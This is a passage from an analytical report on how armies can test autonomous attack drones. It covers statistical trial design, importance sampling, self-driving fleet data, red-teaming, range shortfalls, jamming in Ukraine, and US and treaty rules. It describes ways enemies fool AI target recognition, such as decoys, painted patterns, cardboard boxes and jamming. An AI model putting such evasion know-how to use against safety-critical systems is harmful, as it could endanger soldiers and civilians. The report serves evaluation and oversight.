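Every drone runs the same software, so flying one drone 299 times tests for software faults as well as flying 299 drones once each, as long as the conditions vary in the same way.

Because the drones share software, a single trigger, such as low sun at a certain angle, can also disable nearly the whole fleet at once. The zero-failure rule puts an upper limit on the average failure rate, but not on the damage on the worst day. To rule out a trigger that occurs on one day in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 independent days without a failure. That is more than eight years of daily flights, no matter how many drones they fly each day.

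An army might try to reduce this risk by giving different software to different drones. Aircraft designers have considered something similar, where several teams write separate versions of a program and the computers vote on the result. Butler and Finelli illustrate its appeal with a calculation that assumes the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion.

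Separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and neural networks trained on the same photographs may well do so too. Different software could still prevent some fleet-wide failures, but testers can't calculate the benefit by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

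### A trillion combinations and covering arrays

The Department of Defense lists ten factors for weather alone, from temperature to the angle of the sun, before it gets to terrain, clutter and the enemy. Suppose testers settle on 20 factors and give each only four levels, such as no wind, light wind, strong wind and gale. The number of combinations is

4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776,

or about 1.1 trillion, which agrees with the department's estimate of "billions to trillions". A simulator that completed 1,000 missions a second would need 35 years to run them all.

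Testers can use the zero-failure rule without trying every combination. A random sample of 299 missions gives the same limit on the failure rate whether there are a thousand combinations or a trillion, just as a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. However, the limit applies only to the average failure rate across all missions. If all the combinations are equally likely, the drone could fail in nearly 11 billion of them and still have a failure rate just under 1%.

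Testers who want to find faults, not estimate a rate, can use a covering array. This is a list of trials in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. With three factors at two levels there are eight combinations, but four trials cover all the pairs:

| Trial | Light | Wind | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Midday | Calm | Off |
| 2 | Midday | Strong | On |
| 3 | Low sun | Calm | On |
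| 4 | Low sun | Strong | Off |

For any two columns, all four possible pairs appear. The reduction in trials grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors at four levels have 3,040 pairs of settings, and each trial covers 190 of them. A good array can cover every pair in a few dozen trials, while testing every combination would take 1.1 trillion.

The covering array in the small table can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once. It pairs low sun with strong wind, low sun with jamming, and strong wind with jamming, but never combines all three. If the drone fails only in that combination, it will pass all four trials. In the larger problem, a particular combination of three settings has only about a 40% chance of appearing in 35 trials. Covering every such combination would take at least 64 trials, and in practice considerably more.

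Even when a pair of conditions is tested, the trials may miss the fault it causes. Each pair occurs only about twice in 35 trials, so a drone that fails 20% of the time in strong wind and low sun will probably pass both trials. One failure can also hide another. If strong jamming ends a flight in the first minute, the testers learn nothing about the netting and dust they had planned for the tenth minute. The array also leaves out any factor that nobody listed, such as crossing the International Date Line, which disabled the F-22s.

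Testers shouldn't apply the zero-failure rule to results from an array of test conditions, because the array may include gales as often as calm air, while the drone may meet a gale in only one mission out of a hundred.

### Harsher trials

Testers can reduce the number of trials by making failures more common. Suppose they know that a certain level of jamming makes the drone ten times as likely to lose its target as ordinary jamming does. If the drone passes 299 trials at that level, they can exclude a failure rate of 1% there, and therefore 0.1% under ordinary jamming. This would take nearly 2,700 fewer drones than testing under ordinary jamming.

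The factor of ten is the weak point, because testers usually get it from a fitted curve whose tail is uncertain. For some faults the factor may be less than one. For example, thick cloud makes flying harder, but it also blocks the low sun that blinds the camera, so a drone that passes every trial in cloud could still fail on a clear evening.

Testers can also run the software faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that this can help with slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the same test would take over a million years. Running copies on many computers reduces the time, but only for faults that can appear on a computer without the rest of the drone.

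### Importance sampling

In a simulation, testers can make dangerous conditions more common and then correct for having done so. This method is called importance sampling. If f(x) is the probability of conditions x in real use and g(x) is their probability in the simulation, each failure counts with a weight of f(x)/g(x). The estimate from N simulated missions is

failure rate = (1/N) × sum of f(x)/g(x) over the failed missions.

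In the earlier example, a gust, a loss of satellite navigation and a flash of sun each had a 1 in 50 chance of occurring at the critical moment, and together they sent the drone to the wrong road in one mission out of 125,000. Suppose the simulator now produces each event half the time. All three occur in one mission out of eight, so 1,000 missions give about 125 failures. Each event is 25 times as common as in reality, and each failure therefore has a weight of 1/25³, or 1/15,625. The estimate is

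(1/1,000) × 125 × (1/15,625) = 1/125,000.

The estimate has a margin of error of about 16% either way. Without importance sampling, the testers would need about 18 million simulated missions to get the same precision.

The method is this efficient only because the testers already knew which three events to make more common. Suppose the software also has a timing fault that affects one mission in 10,000 when none of the three events occurs. That fault would cause about twelve times as many failures in service. But only about 125 of the 1,000 simulated missions would be free of all three events, so the testers would almost certainly miss the fault and report far too low a failure rate. They can guard against this by also running some missions under ordinary conditions, but changing the conditions cannot correct errors in the simulator.

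### Evidence from before the trials

Testers usually start with results from bench tests and simulators, and perhaps from an earlier version of the system. The Department of Defense recommends using Bayesian statistics to combine this evidence with the new trials, but the answer can depend heavily on how much weight testers give to the old evidence.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which surveys methods for self-driving cars, describes a more careful version called conservative Bayesian inference. The testers state only the beliefs they can support, then assume the worst about everything else.

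Suppose they are 80% sure before the trials that the drone fails in at most 0.1% of missions. They want to be 95% sure that it fails in at most 1%. The pessimistic assumption is that in the favourable case the failure rate is exactly 0.1%, and otherwise it is just above 1%, where a bad drone is hardest to detect. After n passes, their confidence is

0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after 173 passes, compared with 299 under the zero-failure rule. If they had been only 50% sure at the start, they would need 326. The two methods aren't strictly comparable, since the first gives a probability for the drone and the zero-failure rule describes how often the test would mislead. But the example shows that weak prior evidence may not reduce the number of trials needed.

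The conclusion then depends on whether the initial 80% is justified. For instance, the long record of General Atomics' old autopilot was poor evidence that the new one would be reliable, and an error by the new one caused the YFQ-42A to crash.

### Miles driven by self-driving fleets

Self-driving cars offer the best evidence of what a large fleet in service can establish. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to deaths on American roads. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

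Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would require even more driving, 8.8 billion miles. A company would have to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. At the time, Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

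Google's project later became Waymo, and by June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. That is close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. The mileage alone doesn't show whether the cars' death rate is below the national rate, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths, and one death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's public comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate is also an imperfect standard for a fleet that works in a few cities.

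For more common outcomes, the evidence is now strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It had 3 of these more serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Even if Waymo was lucky and the long-run average for that distance is about 9, the top of the 95% confidence interval, the reduction would still be about 85%.

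More miles have mainly made it possible to study rarer outcomes. Jang notes that an early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, had already found an 80% reduction in crashes with injuries. The fleet has since driven 38 times as far, and that estimate has hardly changed, but there is now enough data to draw some conclusions about serious injuries.

The assumptions that limit range trials also apply here. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. Results can also vary by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which summarises the study by Teoh and colleagues, the rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample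 was small, so that result may be due to chance.

The miles also come from different versions of the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts three versions in Waymo's crash reports between June 2025 and April 2026. In the first half of 2026, the fleet drove about 15 million miles a month in the four cities the paper covers. If each version lasted three or four months, it would have driven roughly 50 million miles. That is plenty for studying injuries but far too little for studying deaths. Waymo uses other evidence to approve a new release, and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

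Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that test-driving couldn't show in advance that failures were rare. Companies instead accepted some uncertainty and limited the harm that could result. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes the common practice of deploying a new type of vehicle on a small scale first and expanding only if there are no surprises.

### What a seldom-used weapon can borrow

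Unlike a robotaxi, which does its real job every day, an attack drone may spend years in a crate, so an army can't wait for a record of successful missions to build up. But the army can collect evidence on the parts of the mission that the drone can perform in peacetime.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, proposes two ways to do this. The first is to build a recorder into every system, so that exercises and routine missions also produce test data. The second is to introduce abilities in stages, much as hospitals let young doctors do more over time. The army first approves the least risky ability for use under supervision. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones, and the army gives it more freedom if those decisions prove sound.

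For the attack drone, this could mean using it at first only to find and report vehicles. Suppose an army flies 100 unarmed drones twice a week and records every vehicle they would have attacked. That makes 10,400 flights a year. If the flights were independent and none included a wrong choice of target, they would rule out an error rate above about 0.03% per flight. A destructive trial of the same size would cost $520 million at the price used earlier.

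The flights would provide less evidence than the same number of more varied trials, because many would take place over the same training areas and in the same weather. People would also have to check what the drone saw, including vehicles it ignored. Sending the data home may be difficult too. The National Academies committee warns that units deployed abroad often lack the fast connections that commercial AI systems rely on. Every major software update would restart the count, so the army would gain most by keeping one version in service for several months.

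Harsher trials work well for motors, batteries and radio links, where testers have good reason to expect more failures under more stress. Importance sampling works for gusts and sensor faults whose real frequency engineers can measure. Neither method can estimate the probability that an opponent will find and repeat the one condition that defeats the drone. Evidence from an earlier model should count only for the parts that haven't changed.

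Unarmed flights leave out the dive and the strike, but an army with cheap drones could afford 299 destructive trials of the whole mission and exclude a failure rate of 1%. It could combine these trials with the recorded flights to exclude a lower failure rate for the choice of target in ordinary surroundings. It could not afford enough trials to be sure that the drone would strike a civilian vehicle in fewer than one mission in a million. For that, it would have to limit where and when the drone may attack, or keep a person involved in the decision.

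## Can a range reproduce an enemy who looks for weaknesses?

The zero-failure rule works for conditions that arise by chance. In a war, however, the enemy chooses many of the conditions and looks for ones in which the drone fails. An adversarial failure is one that an opponent causes on purpose. More flights under ordinary conditions reveal little about how often such failures will happen, because that depends on what the enemy knows and can do.

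### One condition in a million

Suppose that the attack drone's software ignores any truck with a certain pattern of patches on its roof, and that mud, rust and repairs produce this pattern on one truck in a million. In 10,000 missions, an army has about a 1% chance of meeting even one such truck.

If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every truck, the drone fails on every mission, even though its software hasn't changed. Even if the enemy paints only half its trucks and the pattern works four times out of five, the drone fails on 40% of missions.

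Let f(x) be the probability of conditions x in ordinary use, g(x) their probability once the enemy has influenced them, and h(x) the probability that the drone fails in them. Then

failure rate in war = sum of g(x)h(x) ≤ k × sum of f(x)h(x),

where k is the largest factor by which the enemy can make any condition more common. The last sum is the ordinary failure rate, which testers can measure. Suppose a quarter of the test missions took place at night, and the enemy's only countermeasure is to move its trucks at night. Then k is 4, and testers who have excluded an ordinary failure rate above 1% can exclude one above 4% in the war. For the painted trucks, k is a million and the limit is useless. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes a similar point about machine learning in general: a model with a low average error may still perform arbitrarily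 badly on a particular input.

An enemy trying patterns at random would need about a million attempts to find the right one, but the search doesn't have to be random. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) used programs that predict which starting conditions will make a simulated car or walking robot fail, and found failures with far less testing than a random search needed. Finding a single failure at random could take more simulation than training the system. The researchers could run their simulations as often as they liked, so an enemy who only glimpses the drone in flight has a harder task. An enemy who has captured a working drone may not be much worse off than the researchers.

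Testing a weapon against the harshest attack may not show that it can withstand milder ones. That inference works for a wing, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that it generally doesn't hold for existing car autopilots, which may pass a critical test and then fail a less critical one. An enemy might likewise do better with a weaker jammer, if it leaves the attack drone relying on a bad satellite position instead of switching to its camera.

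Most enemies want the drone to miss its target, not to hit a bus, but their efforts to make it miss can also endanger civilians. If the enemy disguises its trucks as farm vehicles, and the developers respond by making the software less strict about what counts as an enemy truck, the drone is more likely to attack real farmers.

### Eight Marines and a detector

Armed forces can look for adversarial failures with a red team, a group of testers who play the opponent and try to make the system fail. The red team in the best-known example had a cardboard box among its equipment.

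Phil Root, a DARPA official, told this story to Paul Scharre of CNAS for the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes his account. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, Root challenged eight Marines to touch the robot without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one approached behind a fir tree he was carrying.

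WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) gives a similar summary of the book. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) shortens the story to Marines who hid in boxes and pretended to be trees. These three versions all go back to Root, so they count as one piece of evidence. He had no obvious reason to invent a failure by his own agency's system. But neither Task and Purpose nor WashU reports how often the system detected people who simply walked up to it, so a reader can't tell whether it was easy to fool or poor at detecting anyone.

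Eight attempts are enough here because all of them succeeded. Counting each pair as a single attempt still leaves six successes out of six, which excludes an evasion rate below about 61% for tricks like these, provided the attempts were independent. If the testers had picked approaches at random from the ways soldiers normally move, hardly anyone would have somersaulted, and the detector might have passed.

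Scharre told Task and Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023, and it is even less of a guide to current systems. A newer detector might well notice a walking tree, but its makers would still have to find out what else it misses. The Marines took only a day to find weaknesses in the older detector when they were free to choose their methods and had a game to win.

### What a red team's result supports

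A red-team trial shows which failures a particular team found with the access, equipment and time it had. The team's success rate does not measure how often the drone would fail in service, because the team chose the conditions.

If the team finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how good the team is. Suppose the testers think there is a 70% chance that the drone has a weakness an enemy could use. If the team would find such a weakness only 30% of the time, finding nothing should lower the testers' estimate to 62%. If the team would find it 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to 19%.

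Testers can get some idea of a team's skill by secretly planting ten weaknesses in a copy of the drone and counting how many the team finds. They can also estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered by using two teams that don't talk to each other. If one team finds eight weaknesses, the other finds six, and three are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 8 × 6 / 3 = 16. The teams have found 11 different weaknesses between them, so about five remain. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes all weaknesses are equally easy to find, and both teams will tend to miss the difficult ones.

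A test that finds no weaknesses is more convincing if the testers had access to the software. A team that can read the code and run it on a bench can try far more attacks than one that has to fly the drone each time. According to DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency's SABER programme, which is building a red team for military AI, will give the team different amounts of information about the systems it attacks to see what difference this makes. If a red team succeeds only when it has the software, the drone's safety depends on the enemy never recovering a working copy, which is unlikely when an army sends thousands of the drones across the front line.

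The number of attempts matters too. Suppose one enemy unit has a 2% chance each month of finding a weakness. An equally able red team has a 6% chance of finding it in three months, but an enemy with 100 such units has an 87% chance in the first month, and the unit that finds it can tell the others. A red team therefore has to be much better than any single enemy unit, or work much faster, to find the weakness first.

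Rewards also affect how hard the team looks for weaknesses. A team employed by the developer may be reluctant to find a serious flaw a week before delivery. An army can reward the team for finding failures, as Root did by making the trial a contest, but it should count failures with the same cause only once. Otherwise, the team may submit many versions of the same trick.

Even a skilled and motivated red team has to guess what the enemy will try. The Department of Defense lists this as a limitation of adversarial testing and recommends that red teams keep attacking a system after it enters service. Scharre similarly warned in an interview with 80,000 Hours that even if a system does well in testing, "we don't know what the enemy is going to do."

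Laboratory attacks can also make a system look weaker than it is. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (SABER) notes that researchers usually test attacks on AI under much cleaner conditions than those on a battlefield, and concludes that the security risks of AI in the field remain largely unknown. A trick that fools a camera in a laboratory may fail in rain, or when the system has a second sensor. But Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, told DARPA that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine different kinds of attack. SABER's red team has to consider effects on several sensors, such as the cameras and laser range-finder of a RACER vehicle.

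### What American ranges lack

A red team's equipment limits how realistically it can imitate an enemy. Each year the Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, lists what American ranges are missing. The office has a reason to stress these gaps because it is asking for money to fill them, but it is also admitting that its own assessments are incomplete.

For drones, the most serious gap in what ranges can reproduce is jamming. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal year 2024 reports that no American range has enough transmitters, or enough kinds of them, to reproduce the jamming of radar, satellite navigation and data links that a major power could carry out. The fiscal year 2025 edition presents the problem as a recommendation to invest in much the same equipment. The partly outdated jammers in the Artemis trial defeated the drones, but if the drones had passed, that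 would have been weak evidence of how they would perform against a modern opponent.

Copies of enemy equipment may also behave too simply. In 2024, DOT&E reported that most equipment that imitates enemy radars reproduces only the signal, without the processing that lets a real radar follow a target and resist interference. Such a copy can't react when a drone tries to deceive it, so the drone's success is weak evidence that it could deceive a real radar.

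The copies also arrive late. Ed Greer, a former Pentagon testing official, told the National Academies committee that it takes an average of three to five years to turn intelligence about a new threat into something testers can use. That delay probably applies mainly to complex systems such as radars and missiles. A range can copy a new kind of camouflage net from a photograph much faster.

Testers can't jam signals freely, because civilian aircraft and phones use the same airwaves. DOT&E reported in 2024 that it was difficult to jam and spoof satellite navigation (spoofing means broadcasting false signals so that a receiver computes the wrong position) often and on several ranges at once, partly because of aviation rules. The National Academies' *Conclusion and Summary of Recommendations by Actor* recommends protecting the radio bands that tests need, considering the use of allied countries'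 ranges, and studying whether the Pentagon could build large enclosed sites for signals unsuited to the open air. A small drone could fly inside such a site, but it couldn't fly a 15-kilometre mission in changing weather there.

Ranges are also short of space. In 2025, DOT&E reported that both American and enemy weapons can reach far beyond the airspace available on the ranges. This matters less for a short-range attack drone than for a missile, unless testers want to fly dozens of drones against jammers spread over a whole front. DOT&E also wants safe areas, with reserved radio frequencies, where several uncrewed systems can operate together.

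The National Academies committee warns that enemy surveillance increasingly makes it unwise to test sensitive capabilities in the open. If testers show that a certain kind of jamming defeats the drone, they may reveal to the enemy the weakness they hoped to repair. They can run the most sensitive trials in simulation, as the Navy and Air Force do with some of theirs, but they then depend on a model of the enemy. DOT&E reports that major rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated models of them. Recent Navy programmes for electronic warfare had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

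A real enemy also combines jammers with radars, aircraft, guns and soldiers who share information, and one unit may distract a drone while another attacks its link. The National Academies committee heard a proposal to connect many of the country's ranges into a "range of ranges", and DOT&E supports work on the necessary networks. Connecting ranges would let testers stage a larger battle, but someone would still have to decide how the imitation enemy fights.

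These problems are worst for expensive systems that have to survive a major power's air defences. Many of the tricks that might defeat a small attack drone need only paint, netting or plywood, which any range can afford, but there is a shortage of people to think them up. Steckler reports that a May 2025 memorandum cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. In its report for that fiscal year, DOT&E says it needs more trained testers to play cyber attackers and plans to study the effects of recent workforce reductions.

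### Decoys and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how much an enemy can change a weapon's results in a short time. Steckler describes both sides using inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens, and cloaks that hide soldiers from heat sensors.

Suppose the attack drone recognises 99% of real trucks, but the enemy puts out three convincing decoys for each one. If the drone can't tell them apart and strikes the first it finds, only about a quarter of its strikes hit a truck. A range with only real trucks can't show this. In 2025, DOT&E asked for replicas of enemy vehicles with the camouflage and decoys their crews typically use. Adding these to a range would be a cheap improvement.

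The best-known figures on jamming concern the Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation and is not an autonomous weapon system. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in a statement to Congress that its success rate was 70% when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes the statement. At those rates, gunners would have needed about 1.4 shells per hit at first and about 17 six weeks later. If the success rate fell by a constant percentage each day, it halved about every 12 days.

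Other reports support the general pattern. The Japan Times (2024) carried a New York Times article about two confidential Ukrainian reports, which found that the shells and a guided bomb worked well at first and then lost effectiveness. A Washington Post article in the Sun Journal describes similar problems with other satellite-guided munitions. Kyiv Post mentions a worst case of one hit in 19 shells, close to Patt's 6%, but cautions that factors other than jamming may have contributed. Both figures may come from the same Ukrainian research, so their agreement doesn't confirm them. Even if the real fall was only half as large, the first month's results would still be a poor forecast for the third.

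### Testing in combat

If ranges can't imitate the enemy well enough, an army at war can test its weapons against the real one. Steckler, who interviewed members of the Ukrainian armed forces, reports that Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system before 2022, and now takes as little as two weeks. In the United States, Robert Behler, a former head of DOT&E, told the National Academies committee that even if engineers could update the F-35 fighter as fast as a phone app, testing the update would still take a year.

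A wartime enemy looks for weaknesses as a red team does, but with stronger motivation, its own equipment and no safety rules. Its soldiers counter drones in ways that no range has staged. Steckler notes that the Switchblade, an American attack drone, did badly against Russian jamming because its initial testing had been too limited, and that some other American firms succeeded only after developing and testing their products at the front.

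Combat results are hard to interpret, though. An attack drone destroys its own memory when it explodes, and nobody can inspect the target afterwards to check what it was. When a drone vanishes, its crew may not know whether a jammer, a software fault or a rifle brought it down. Units also choose when to use a new drone, and may save it for days when the jamming is light. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20% to 70–80%, though their strikes remain imprecise. Differences in flying conditions probably don't explain all of such a large increase, but without comparing flights with and without the software under similar conditions, nobody can calculate how much the software contributed.

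The results also go out of date. Patt told Congress that a new weapon is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. If so, even Ukraine's fastest approval takes as long as that period lasts, and by the time a report reaches an American range six months later, the enemy it describes has changed tactics several times. Results from one war also may not apply to another opponent. According to Steckler, China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

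Ukraine can take this approach because most of its drones are cheap and have human pilots. A soldier told Steckler that his side doesn't worry about fielding something that fails: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This makes sense when a drone won't take off or loses its video link, because the crew notices at once and the army loses a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. The unit that happened to receive the new model may also lose soldiers whom the drone was supposed to protect. But for a country fighting for its survival, waiting a year for a better drone could lead to more deaths than fielding a flawed one.

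The same reasoning doesn't work for software that picks its own targets. An army can't stop using a drone that attacks civilian vehicles until it learns about the attacks, and if jamming has cut the video link, there may be nobody watching. If the army recognises one in five wrong strikes, the drone will on average have made five by the time the army discovers the first. The civilians in those vehicles had no say in the trial, whereas soldiers at least know they are using new equipment.

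An army could reasonably test a drone's radio and navigation in combat while a pilot still chooses the target, and send what it learns about jamming and decoys to a range within days. Testers there could reproduce the enemy's latest tricks and give a red team the drone's software to look for tricks the enemy might try next. They could then use scrap trucks, empty buses and an inert warhead to test how the software chooses targets under those conditions.

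## What else is needed before a system that passed its trials is fielded?

Suppose the attack drone has completed 299 varied trials without striking a wrong vehicle, and two red teams have run out of attacks to try. Someone still has to decide whether troops may use it, and under what conditions. Military rules settle part of that decision, but some of their most important clauses depend on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", which testers can't measure.

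### The clauses of Directive 3000.09

US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the main conditions on them. The president ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, but the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

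Under the directive, every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo verification, validation and realistic testing, however the armed forces buy it. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The attack drone needs both approvals because it searches for trucks. A supervised gun that defends a base against incoming missiles doesn't need them.

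In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approvals from three senior officials. The waiver clause doesn't mention the section on testing or the armed services' separate duty to carry out a legal review, so on paper both still apply.

| What the directive requires | What trials can show | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon finishes its attack within set limits of time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | How often the drone stops when it should | Which limits match the commander's intentions |
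| It works against an adaptive enemy using "realistic and practicable" countermeasures | How it copes with the red team's tricks | Which countermeasures are realistic |
| Developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | How many days a correction takes | How many days are too many |
| The chance and the consequences of failure are minimal | An upper limit on the failure rate | What rate is acceptable |
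| Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Whether crews understand the controls | How much human judgement is appropriate |

The fourth row sets no numerical limit, because the directive defines minimising failure only as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The drone's 299 trials rule out an error rate above 1%, but at a rate just under 1%, an army that launches 10,000 drones could still make almost 100 wrong strikes. Officials have to decide whether to accept the figure that testers supply.

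Human judgement, in the last row, means that a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The weapon can then operate on its own, so a person doesn't have to approve each strike. Testers can check part of this judgement by asking commanders, before each trial, to predict what the drone will do. If a commander expects it to ignore a bus and it attacks the bus, the decision to launch was poorly informed, even if he made it carefully.

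Outsiders can't see how strictly the Pentagon applies any of these clauses. Officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the senior review.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that has joined the treaty and is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Britain has joined the treaty. The United States hasn't, but its directive requires a similar review, with a preliminary review before formal development.

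The lawyers need to know, among other things, whether troops can direct the weapon at a particular military target. Trials provide good evidence on this, but a list of the errors is much more useful to the lawyers than a single score. A drone that picks the right vehicle 98% of the time might make its mistakes at random, or it might make nearly all of them with buses at dusk. In the second case, the lawyers could approve it for use in full daylight only.

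Proportionality is harder to test. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Nobody can measure this balance on a range, because the value of destroying one truck depends on the battle. The commander has to weigh the harm against the advantage before launch, for every place the drone might reach. That is feasible for a ten-minute search of an empty road. If the drone may search a whole district for six hours, people and vehicles will have moved long before it strikes, and the commander's assessment may no longer hold.

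Article 36 prescribes no method of review and no maximum error rate, so two governments could reach different conclusions from the same trial results without either breaking the rule. States also don't have to publish their reviews.

### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Whoever writes one has to state how the trials are supposed to support the decision to field the system. A short one might defend the claim "the drone aborts when it loses its target". This claim corresponds to the directive's requirement that a weapon stop or ask the operator when it can't finish an attack as intended.

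The claim is true only if four smaller claims are true:

1. The drone notices that it has lost the truck.
2. Once it has noticed, its software always commands a pull-out.
3. The airframe can pull out before it hits the ground.
4. Conditions in service resemble those in which engineers checked the first three.

A little physics shows that the third claim is false as it stands. Suppose the drone dives at speed v and angle θ, takes t seconds to react, and then curves upward with acceleration a. If its speed stays constant, it needs a height of

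h = v t sin θ + (v²/a)(1 − cos θ).

A drone diving at 40 metres per second and 45 degrees loses about 38 metres of height before it levels out, if it takes half a second to react and pulls up with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. If the flight computer overheats and takes a full second to react, the drone loses about 52 metres. The claim therefore has to be narrower, for example "the drone aborts if it loses its target above 60 metres". Below that height the designers need another safe action, such as disarming the warhead.

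Each kind of evidence supports a different part of the argument:

| Evidence | What it supports | Where the argument would break |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The code commands a pull-out whenever the "target lost" signal is on | The signal never comes on |
| Simulation | The drone pulls out at thousands of combinations of speed, angle, wind and weight | The model of the airframe is wrong in steep dives |
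| Trials to failure | How late the real drone can lose the truck and still pull out, and what can stop it from noticing | The enemy uses a trick that nobody tried |
| Service records | Aborts still work with worn parts and in ordinary weather | Drones that failed to abort destroyed their own records |

A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Engineers can realistically produce one for the few dozen lines of code that switch the drone from diving to climbing when it loses its target, and it is stronger evidence about that code than any number of flights. But the proof covers only what happens after the code receives the signal that the target is lost. If the truck drives under some trees and the camera software locks onto a tractor on the far side, the code never receives that signal. The drone will keep diving and hit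 the tractor, even though the proof is still valid.

The first claim is therefore the weakest, and testers should use most of their flights to test it. During the drone's dive, they could hide the truck, swap it for a similar vehicle, or blind the camera for half a second. Many of these trials would leave the drone intact, because a drone that aborts successfully keeps flying.

The uncertainties also add up. Suppose trials show that the drone fails to notice the loss at most 1% of the time and fails to pull out at most 1% of the time, with 95% confidence in each limit. If both limits are right, the drone fails to abort in at most 2% of cases, but the confidence that both are right may be only 90%.

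An assurance case can also go badly wrong when its authors already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although the type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the case was full of errors and that the people who worked on it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. One remedy is to pay a separate team to look for flaws in the argument, much as a red team does with the drone.

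### Limiting what the drone may do

An army can respond to the remaining doubts by restricting the drone to the conditions covered by its tests. The directive requires commanders to use these weapons consistently with their testing and certification. This rule is easy to follow for conditions that the crew or the drone can measure, such as wind, darkness or distance from a village, but hard to follow for those most likely to cause errors in learned software. For example, the crew has no instrument for detecting that today's tractors are painted a colour that was missing from the training photographs.

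A related approach is task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for one task at a time. They might certify the drone to find and report vehicles, then to strike a truck that an operator has marked, but not to choose its own targets. Each certificate needs only the evidence relevant to its task, and a fault in one task doesn't have to ground the drone for the others. The approach is weaker when several tasks rely on the same neural network. If developers retrain the network to find trucks under netting, they may change how it tells trucks from buses, so both tasks need new tests.

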